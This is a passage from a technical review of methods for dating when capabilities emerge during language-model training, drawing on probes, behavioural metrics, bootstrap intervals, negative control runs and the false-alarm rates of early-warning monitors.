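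| Average onset of those runs | 53,600 | 76,500 |
| Restricted mean over all runs | 80,400 | 76,500 |

The restricted mean counts a run without an onset as having its onset at the last step. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports this mean up to step 50,000, along with the number of successful runs and the average onset date among those runs. Reporting all three is useful because the restricted mean depends on where training stops. If no run succeeds, it equals the length of training, as *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes in a study of how long training takes to leave a region of possible weights.

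Censoring can also make the dates seem to vary less than they do. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained ten configurations with five seeds each. In the median configuration, the standard deviation of the onset was 8% of its mean. The highest was 18%, in a configuration where success within 150,000 steps could depend on chance. In such a configuration, the latest onsets are the most likely to be missing, so the true spread may be larger.

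Some studies select successful runs. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), 177 of 1,000 runs on one task reached the required final accuracy, 105 met all the selection criteria, and the main analysis used the first 30 of those. This is reasonable for studying how grokking happens when it does, but the dates from the selected runs don't describe what the training recipe usually produces.

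### Resampling runs and items together

An estimated date depends on the choice of both training runs and test items. Testing more runs on the same items doesn't reduce the error from the choice of items. Suppose accuracy at a given step has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs. With ten runs and a separate set of 200 items for each, the standard error of the average accuracy is about 0.015. If all ten runs use the same 200 items and the errors from those items are identical in every run, the standard error is about 0.037.

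The multi-bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for error from both the sample of items and the sample of runs. To apply it to onset dates, a researcher resamples the items as for a single run and separately draws runs with replacement. The researcher then re-dates every drawn run on the same resampled items and takes the median date. The interval comes from the medians across repetitions. To compare two capabilities within the same runs, the researcher uses the same drawn runs for both in each repetition.

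Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method by comparing two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. One appeared to leave less bias than the other. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. The apparently strong evidence from resampling only the runs came from ignoring the limited number of occupations.

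Their proof covers averages such as accuracy, and they expect the method to work for other measures that behave similarly in large samples. But an onset date can jump by thousands of steps when a single item changes, so anyone using the method for dating should first check it on simulated runs with known onsets.

The bootstrap also needs more runs than many studies have. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, which is why *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* treats its intervals as descriptive rather than as reliable confidence intervals. Five runs allow 126 and ten allow 92,378, but resamples can only contain the kinds of run that the researcher observed. If all five runs acquire the capability, every resample has a success rate of 100%, while the binomial interval extends down to 48%. With so few runs, the binomial interval is the better choice for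 the share of successful runs.

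## Decodable information and the ability to use it

A decoding onset marks when a probe can first read a piece of information, but people who ask when a model learned something often mean a different event. In the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the subject's number is decodable once a probe can tell that it is plural, and expressed once the model uses that information to give "are" a higher probability than "is". But a model can also pass an agreement test by a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, so a good score doesn't show that it uses the intended method. These events can happen at different training steps, and a test for one doesn't date the others.

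### How information can be decodable but unused

A language model turns its last hidden state into a prediction with its output weights, which form a matrix with one row per token. The score of token v, called its logit, is

logit of v = h · w_v

where h is the hidden state and w_v is the token's row. The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" if h · (w_are − w_is) is above zero. A linear probe does the same kind of calculation, but the researcher fits its weights to the labels, while the model's weights come from learning to predict text.

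Suppose the hidden states have only two dimensions, and are (1, 2) for plural subjects and (−1, 2) for singular ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If w_are − w_is is (0, −1), its dot product with either hidden state is −2, so the model always predicts "is" and gets half the prompts right. If training changes the difference to (3, −1), the dot products become 1 for plurals and −5 for singulars, and every prediction is correct although the hidden states haven't changed. Training can also change the hidden states so that they differ along a direction the output matrix already uses. In a real run both change at every step, so we can't tell from a rise in the model's accuracy which of them caused it.

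*Learning to Read Out* gives an example from Pythia-1B. At step 1,000, the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" decodes to "is" with that checkpoint's output matrix, but to "are" with the matrix from the end of training.

### Subject-verb agreement in two Pythia models

The study compared probes with the models' own choices between a correct and an incorrect word. The table shows the prompt sets on which a probe scored within 0.1 of chance at step 0.

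| Model and example prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 | Model, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
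| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, "Katherine can't help" (herself or himself) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In all five rows about verbs, a probe could decode almost perfectly at step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choices were at or below chance. On the simplest prompts, Pythia-1B's accuracy had reached 0.80 by step 1,000. The delay was longer for "The author that admires the senators". The probe was already perfect at step 512, but nearly 1,500 steps later the model chose the right verb only 55% of the time.

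The last row, for "herself" and "himself", differs from the others. Neither the probe nor the model did well at step 512, but at step 2,000 the model scored 0.90 and the probe 0.85. The two scores come from slightly different sets of prompts, but it isn't surprising that a model can do better than a probe, since the model has learned from billions of tokens and the probe from at most a couple of thousand labelled prompts. A decoding onset can therefore come later than the behavioural one.

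Some gaps between probe and model scores remained at the end of training. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on Pythia-6.9B scored 1.00 and the model scored 0.75. On prompts like "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe scored about 1.00 and the model scored 0.63. The number prompts are weak evidence of unused knowledge, because a probe already does well on them in the untrained network.

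### Success by the intended means

The design of a test determines which shortcuts can pass it. In the simplest agreement prompts, the noun nearest the verb is always singular, so a model that matched the verb to that noun would always choose "is" and score 50%. In prompts like "The judge by the street", the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 cases, so the same shortcut would score about 52%. The final scores of 100% and 97% rule out this shortcut.

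A test of capital cities in the same study gives weaker evidence. The model chooses between the right capital and a wrong one, and the wrong one is Paris for most of the 26 countries. A model that gave Paris a low probability for any reason would pass most of the test. On another task, "Which is smaller, 64 or 84?", Pythia-6.9B's accuracy rose to about 0.75 early in training but ended at 0.45, which suggests that the early success didn't come from a lasting ability to compare numbers.

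Researchers can test what a model relies on by removing information from it and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Learning to Read Out* broke Pythia-1B's final output matrix down into thousands of features, each a direction shared by a group of tokens. The researchers used half of the simple agreement prompts to find the eight features that most favoured the correct verb. They then applied the reconstructed matrix to hidden states from step 1,000 for the other 160 prompts. Accuracy was 0.900 with all the features, 0.487 without the eight, and 0.938 with only the eight. When they instead removed eight similar features chosen at random, accuracy was 0.931.

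They also removed the eight directions from the hidden states and used the output matrix from step 1,000. This removed at most 1% of each hidden state's length, but accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500. The model's choice of verb at that checkpoint therefore depended on these directions. Both halves of the prompts used the same two verbs, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions matter for other verbs. It also doesn't show that the probe uses the same directions as the model.

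### Decoding old hidden states with other output matrices

If the output matrix learns more slowly than the rest of the network, a matrix from a later checkpoint should predict tokens better from the same hidden states. The study tested this on 173,229 next-token predictions from Wikipedia text in nine languages. Replacing Pythia-1B's output matrix at step 256 with the one from step 1,000, while keeping the hidden states the same, lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (natural-log units), which made the typical probability of the correct token about 4.5 times as high. The same replacement at step 512 lowered the loss by 0.15 nats.

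Most of this text was not in English, although Pythia trained mainly on English. For English alone, the best matrix improved the step-256 predictions by only 0.048 nats, and the step-1,000 matrix made them 0.726 nats worse. A slow output matrix may therefore matter much less for dating when English skills appear than the overall figure suggests.

Changes in the output matrix also can't fully explain agreement. When the study applied output matrices from the other intermediate checkpoints to the hidden states at step 512, the best scored only 0.49 on the simplest set of agreement prompts in both models. The probe showed that a suitable direction existed, but none of these matrices used it. The hidden states probably had to change as well before the model could choose the right verb.

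At step 1,000, using the final output matrix raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the simplest set from 0.800 to 0.925. But when the researchers first rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. The gain therefore depended on directions that had changed between the two checkpoints.

### Changing how fast the output matrix learns

Three of the 31-million-parameter models from the study's learning-rate experiment test more directly whether the output matrix's learning speed affects when a model expresses information. Their output matrices learned at 0.25, 1 and 4 times the usual rate. These models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the researchers replaced agreement with an easier property, how common the next token is. They divided tokens into four frequency classes. A probe predicted the next token's class from the hidden state, and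 the model's own answer was the class of its most probable token.

At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead over the model was largest when the output matrix was trained at the slow rate and smallest at the fast rate. The lead disappeared by step 1,024 at the usual and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate. Swapping output matrices between checkpoints gave a similar result, with the step-512 matrix improving predictions from step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats in the slow model. In the fast model, each checkpoint predicted best with its own matrix.

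This is good evidence that a training setting can change a behavioural date relative to a decoding date, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is in normal models. Each setting had only one run, and the output matrix held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The learning rate also affects the hidden states, because the training signal reaches the rest of the network through the output matrix. From step 2,048 on, the models did better than the probes in every run, so the date when the probes' lead disappeared depends partly on how good the probes were.

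The setting had little effect on the final loss. After 128 steps, the fast model's loss was 1.20 nats below the standard model's and 2.08 nats below the slow model's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A developer who compared these recipes early in training might have wrongly concluded that one was much better.

### Probes on algorithmic tasks

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for a similar gap in small transformers trained on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and arithmetic, at three levels of difficulty. The models had between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. Billa dated a capability to the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which at least half of the model's answers were completely correct. In all but the largest model, Billa also fitted probes at every checkpoint to predict the correct next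 character of the answer. The table shows results for the smallest model on the medium-difficulty version of each task, at the last checkpoint before the model acquired it.

| Task | Model's answers completely correct | Characters the probe predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Parity of six bits | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.79 |
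| Multiplying a one-digit and a two-digit number | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Billa concludes that the hidden states contained the answers before the model could produce them. But the two columns use different measures, as Billa acknowledges, and this could account for much of the gap. Most of the products have three digits. A model that gets each digit right 76% of the time, with independent errors, would get 0.76³ ≈ 44% of three-digit answers right, which is what this model scored.

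In the parity task, the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN", so the first letter determines the rest. A probe could guess the first letter at random and predict each later letter from the ones before it. Across one "ODD" and one "EVEN", it would get all five later letters right and, on average, one of the two first letters, for a score of 6/7 ≈ 0.86. The reported 0.87 is barely higher, so it is not evidence that the hidden states contained the parity.

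Copying is better evidence for Billa's conclusion. An accuracy of 0.81 per digit would give about 35% correct answers, but the model got none right. Answer length also doesn't easily explain the gap in modular arithmetic, since about nine in ten answers have a single digit. Neither result shows that the answers could be decoded long before the model could produce them, because the table describes the checkpoint just before acquisition, and checkpoints in this part of training were 100 steps apart.

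Billa's longer leads come from a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of hidden states, which measures their spread in one direction, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the states spread equally in two directions and not at all in others, RankMe is 2. RankMe fell sharply early in training and then recovered. It reached its lowest point before the capability appeared in all 54 combinations of three hard tasks, six model sizes and three seeds.

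That perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because RankMe usually reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, well before a model could learn any capability that took thousands of steps. RankMe also didn't predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

Billa then measured RankMe in three Pythia models, without fitting probes. RankMe again fell and recovered, and it ranked seven benchmarks in nearly the same order in the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models. Billa found no lead on those benchmarks, which he considers easy for the larger models. On a harder task, putting objects in order from written clues, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, apparently counted from when RankMe recovered, around step 1,000. Because that recovery comes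 early, the figure mostly reflects how long the model took to learn the task. These results don't show whether the information was decodable before the Pythia models could use it.

### Testing a probe at another checkpoint

So far, each probe has been tested only at the checkpoint where it was fitted. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a method called temporal generalization, which also tests each classifier at every other time point. The results form a matrix with one row for each training time and one column for each test time. The diagonal is the ordinary decoding curve, and the other cells show whether the same pattern of activity carries the information at different times.

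In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each one worked only near the time it was trained on. For a slightly later response, to rare melodies, a single classifier worked throughout, which produced a square block of high scores. The diagonal scores, from training and testing at the same time, would not have distinguished a changing pattern from a stable one.

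The following invented example applies the method to checkpoints. Nothing is decodable at step 1,000. At steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, the number of the subject is equally decodable, but the direction that separates singular from plural rotates by 45 degrees from each of these checkpoints to the next. If the noise is the same in all directions, a probe's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d × cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the strength of the signal in standard deviations of the noise, and θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the one that separates the classes at the test checkpoint. With d = 1.28, the expected accuracies are as follows.

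| Trained at step | Tested at 1,000 | Tested at 2,000 | Tested at 4,000 | Tested at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

To date decodability, researchers need to train a new probe at each checkpoint, because the representation can move during training. A single probe trained at step 2,000 would fall to chance accuracy by step 8,000, although the model still had the information. Using only a probe trained at step 8,000 and testing it on earlier checkpoints would put the onset at step 4,000, when the information was already decodable at step 2,000. The rest of the matrix, where probes are tested at checkpoints other than their own, shows whether the representation stayed in place.

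If the direction reversed completely, the old probe would score 0.10 because it would usually label singular as plural and plural as singular. King and Dehaene describe several brain studies with such below-chance results. They also note that a classifier trained on a strong signal generalizes better to a weak one than the reverse. A probe from a late checkpoint might therefore succeed at an early one even if a probe trained on the weak early signal fails at the late one.

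A probe can also fail for a more trivial reason, such as a uniform shift in its outputs. Suppose the outputs are around −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and further training of the model adds 3 to all of them. Every output is now positive, so the probe labels everything plural and scores 50%, although it separates the classes as well as before. King and Dehaene recommend measuring the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random plural prompt gets a higher output than a random singular one. The shift doesn't change this probability. As with a pooled probe, no test item should have been in the training set at any checkpoint.

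In brain recordings, information may be decodable at two times by separate classifiers that fail to generalize from one time to the other. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* interprets this failure as evidence that different populations of neurons are active. That inference would be too strong for checkpoints, because the same units can carry the information in different combinations, as in the example with the rotating direction.

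It makes sense to test a probe at another checkpoint in the same run because the later network was trained from the earlier one's weights. It usually doesn't make sense between runs with different initial weights, because hidden dimension 17 in one run has no particular relation to dimension 17 in another. For example, we could renumber the hidden dimensions of a trained network and rearrange its weights to match. Its outputs would be identical, but a probe fitted before the change would fail.

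To compare runs, a researcher can first align them by giving both networks the same items and finding the rotation R that minimizes

Σ ‖R hᵢ − hᵢ′‖²

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the two networks' hidden states for item i. The alignment needs different items from the test, and preferably many more items than hidden dimensions, because otherwise the rotation can fit noise. If a probe still fails after alignment, the runs may represent the information differently, or a rotation may be too simple to relate them.

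### How the behavioural metric changes the date

Dating a capability by the model's answers avoids many of these problems. It uses no probe that could have learned the task instead of the model, and it measures what the model can do. A developer who wants to know when a model can first write working malware needs a behavioural test. But the date depends on how the researcher scores the answers.

Much of the debate about this concerns model size rather than training time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that the results of smaller models don't predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and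 an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, then accuracy is roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10. Independence is only approximately true. A smooth rise in p can look like a jump in accuracy on whole answers. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. At 0.1% accuracy, a model will usually get no questions right on a test of a few hundred.

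The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Suppose p is 0.10 at step 0 and rises by 0.01 every 1,000 steps. The step at which accuracy reaches 50% then depends heavily on the answer's length.

| Tokens in the answer | Probability per token needed for 50% accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 77,000 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83,000 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but improvement was smooth when they counted how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing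 metrics.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest reply for dating purposes because it used intermediate checkpoints. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared each checkpoint's benchmark scores with its training loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

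The analysis of the two exam benchmarks also used continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But before the threshold it was no better than 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%. The early improvement could come from making fewer confident guesses, without any knowledge of the answers.

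This is good evidence that a capability can have a real onset under a continuous metric, but not that it appears in a sudden jump, since scores rose gradually after the threshold and the checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, or roughly 20,000 Pythia steps. Other replies do report abrupt changes. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, though none of these measures success at a task. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

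However, a continuous metric doesn't always give the better date. In Billa's models, the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, the models typically answered 0% to 15% of questions correctly, so few people would say they had the capability.

The threshold for counting a capability as present can reverse the order of two events. In Billa's model with 85 million parameters, the lowest point of RankMe came before the capability in 22% of the hard tasks when the threshold was halfway through the rise in log-probability. This share was 78% with a threshold at three quarters of the rise and 100% with one at 90%.

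Even a continuous score depends on the output matrix, so it can't separate a change in the hidden states from a change in how the model converts them into outputs. An average over a mixed set of questions can also hide when the model learned to answer each kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, and checking whether an apparent jump remains under a different metric.

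The onset date can also depend on which answers the test allows. When the fully trained Pythia-6.9B had to choose between two verb forms after prompts like "The author that admires the senators", it was right 75% of the time, but the correct verb was never the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. This capability would therefore have an onset date under a two-choice test but not under a test that required the model to produce the verb. On prompts like "The capital of France is", the same model always chose correctly between two options, and the correct city was the most probable token 96% of the time.

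## Measuring false alarms with runs that never gain the capability

The calculation behind a 5% false-alarm threshold assumes, depending on the method, that the items are independent, the labels are exchangeable, or the noise has a certain smoothness. If that assumption is wrong, the actual rate may not be 5%. Researchers can measure the rate by applying the whole procedure to data that contain no effect and counting how often it reports one.

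The two rates can differ a lot. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as if the people had been performing a task, with 1,000 group analyses for each combination of settings. When the first threshold was lenient, cluster methods that relied on formulas gave false positives in far more than 5% of analyses, because real scans are not equally smooth everywhere. Eklund and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used that threshold. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier test on 1,484 resting scans, had found false positives in up to 70% of analyses.

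Permutation tests did better, but the sign-reversal test for a single group also failed on some data. Eklund and colleagues traced this to artefacts that were similar in many people, probably from breathing and heartbeat. The test could fail in the same way when applied across training runs that share an artefact, such as a set of unusually easy items.

Critics objected that a resting brain is active, so some of the "false" positives might be real. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that they had also randomly split people doing the same task into two groups and found the same error rates. Any measured false positive rate depends on whether the data contain a real effect.

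Decoding studies can measure false alarms in the period before the stimulus, when there is no stimulus information to decode. In *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025) processed seven EEG experiments in 2,592 ways each, and some clusters of above-chance decoding extended into that period. One likely cause was filters that use later samples to smooth earlier ones. Kessler and colleagues advise decoding the pre-stimulus baseline as well to reveal such errors. Averaging each checkpoint's accuracy with that of later checkpoints would likewise make a capability's onset appear too early.

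Step 0 is the only checkpoint in a training run from before any learning. Researchers can't use it to measure how often a procedure gives false alarms over thousands of steps in which the model learns other things. For that they need negative runs, in which the model trains normally but can't acquire the capability.

### Building a negative run

A developer can prevent a capability from forming by removing the data that teach it or a part of the network that it needs, but removing the data may only weaken the capability. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Pythia's recipe, but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, including most of the reward for copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating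 random sequences was 66% lower than a normal model's, so about a third of the ability remained. An alarm from a copying monitor in this run might therefore well be correct.

Their control is worth imitating. To check that the blocked model was not simply undertrained, they ignored the same number of tokens at random in another run. At step 5,000, the control model repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the blocked one. Apart from lacking the capability, a negative run should differ as little as possible from a normal run, because the absence of false alarms on a model that has learned almost nothing is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable.

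Safety research may provide larger negative runs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from the training text. For their largest models, this slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. Such a model would still learn medicine eventually, but not within an ordinary training budget. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. Researchers could use such pairs to test a monitor for dangerous knowledge if they have checkpoints from throughout training.

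### Forecasting when copying appears

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used negative runs to test an early-warning signal for copying by induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had linked the sudden formation of these heads during training to an improvement in how well models use earlier text. Induction heads depend on another kind of attention head, the previous-token head, which records for each token the one before it. Since the previous-token head has to form first, its appearance might signal that copying will soon follow.

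Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's successor depended only on that token, except that some sequences recurred within a text. Thirty of the models had two layers, differed only in their seeds, and could learn to copy. Ten others trained on the same language without the repetition, so they had no reason to learn copying. The remaining five had only one layer, so they could not form induction heads. Howe dated copying to the point where repetition improved predictions by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

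Copying appeared in all 30 normal runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm preceded it in every run, by a median of 975 steps, and the order of the alarms almost matched the order of the onsets (rank correlation 0.977). A training-loss threshold chosen with hindsight ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a signal is useful, because a signal that detects the change as it happens will also have one.

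Howe then used the forecasting errors in 15 runs to forecast an interval wide enough to contain 90% of new onsets. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, a forecaster who knew the recipe could only have given the full range of onsets, which is 1,750 steps wide instead of 300.

Howe acknowledges that this calibration was not blind. The later tests are better evidence because Howe fixed the rule publicly before training the new models. One test used a wider network and less repetition, and another used a new table of which tokens follow which.

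| Test | Onsets inside the forecast interval | False alarms from the previous-token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New table of successors | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The fixed delay of 975 steps worked in these tests because the changes hardly affected the speed of learning. But halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the onset, with a median of 0.843. So the new rule multiplies the alarm step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the ends of the predicted interval for the onset. In a blind test with another learning rate, the intervals contained all five onsets.

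This rule handles changes of speed but is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the range of onsets in the original 30 runs. Five successes with such a wide interval are encouraging but don't show that the fraction is constant in general.

Howe also examined public models. In five Pythia runs, the previous-token signal was already strong at the checkpoint before copying appeared, and the order was the same in two generations of OLMo. But none of the Pythia runs is a negative run, and all five acquired copying between the same two checkpoints, so they can't show whether the signal predicts which runs will acquire it early or late.

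### A language in which the signal fails

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms. The head didn't form, because a model could predict the language in those runs from the current token alone. These negative runs were therefore an easy test for the signal, whose score never exceeded 0.061, well below the threshold.

To make the test harder, Howe designed a language where the next token depended on both the current token and the one before it. This made a previous-token head useful whether or not the model could copy. In ten runs where the model couldn't learn to copy, the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

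No stricter significance threshold would have prevented these false alarms, because the measurement was correct. The previous-token head had formed, and the mistake was to infer that copying would follow. Corrections for multiple tests limit only measurement errors. A negative run also tests the inference, but only if the signal is useful to the model for something other than copying. This is probably true when the model trains on ordinary text. After "New York", for example, "York" alone is a poor guide to what comes next, so using the previous token improves a language model's predictions even if it never copies anything.

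To fix this, Howe used a combined rule, set before the test, that requires the previous-token signal and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The improvement alone had given temporary false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it ranked the onsets perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

### How much zero false alarms can prove

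If a rule gives a false alarm in a share f of negative runs, it stays silent in all of n independent runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs, all without an alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

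Howe describes the combined rule's false-alarm rate as certified, but ten negative runs without an alarm are compatible with a rate of one in four. A developer would need 59 such runs to show that the rate is below 5%.

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 negative runs, which would put the limit on the false-alarm rate at about 9%. That total combines runs with different rules and languages. Fifteen are the original runs, three come from each of the next two tests, and ten come from the harder language. That leaves two for the test with a new learning rate, but Howe doesn't say how many negative runs that test had or which rule they tested.

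The previous-token signal alone gave no false alarms in the 21 runs from the easier language but gave one in each of the ten runs from the harder language, so a pooled rate of 10 in 31 would be misleading. The combined rule can't go off unless the previous-token signal does, so it was bound to be silent in those 21 runs too. Only the ten runs from the harder language test its additional condition, so the relevant upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 26%.

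The limit also applies only to runs of the same kind. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, or delayed generalization, a monitor that warned 10,400 steps ahead on normal runs gave no warning once Howe changed the training method. It relied on the size of the weights to keep false alarms low, and the new method held that size fixed. A probe that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it gave false alarms on new negative runs and turned out to be detecting mostly the change in method.

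A signal that looks good by other measures can still raise many false alarms. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tried to predict grokking from changes in a model's confidence in the correct answers. Their signal separated grokking from non-grokking runs well, with an AUC of about 0.93. But raising an alarm during training requires a fixed threshold, and the rule they chose went off in four of five grokking runs and six of twelve non-grokking runs, so six of its ten alarms were false. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

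### Alarms for an ability that disappears

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested monitoring for the loss of an ability, rather than its appearance, on runs where the right answer was known. Kakati trained small image networks without labels on synthetic images made from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, linear probes measured how well the factors could be read from the network's features. In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, the probes' scores rose, then fell abruptly and never fully recovered. The training loss kept improving throughout.

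Kakati tested whether anyone could have noticed the decline without the probes, which require known factors. The test applied three standard change-point methods to the loss and to other statistics that need no labels. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the decline, where one epoch was 64,000 new images.

| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
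|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that keeps the outputs close to a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |
| How quickly the feature spectrum falls off | 9 | 5 |
| Estimated dimension of the features | 9 | 6 or 7 |

Even these results overstate performance, because they are the best of about 160 combinations of signal, method and threshold rule. Three checkpoints in each run counted as timely, so even by chance, an alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about 11% of the time in runs with 28 analyzed checkpoints and 23% in runs with 13.

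Kakati set each threshold 10% above the highest value in four control runs, and states that this does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. If a new run without a decline behaves like the controls, each of the five runs is equally likely to have the highest value. The new run therefore has a one in five chance of exceeding the other four, and a somewhat lower chance of exceeding the threshold because of the extra 10%. Two alarms in 13 runs fit this estimate, but six or seven are too many, possibly because the controls used images with a different mixture of shapes.

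By the same reasoning, if a developer sets the threshold at the highest value from N negative runs, the probability of a false alarm in a new run of the same kind is at most 1/(N + 1). Keeping that probability to 5% therefore needs 19 negative runs. Checking the false alarm rate needs additional runs, because the runs used to set the threshold can't exceed it.

One signal did catch 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. To calculate it, Kakati had to compare images that differed in shape but not in energy, which requires knowing the factors in advance. Kakati tried only three detection methods on one kind of image, so the low counts for the other signals don't show that monitoring without labels is impossible.

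### Testing while training continues

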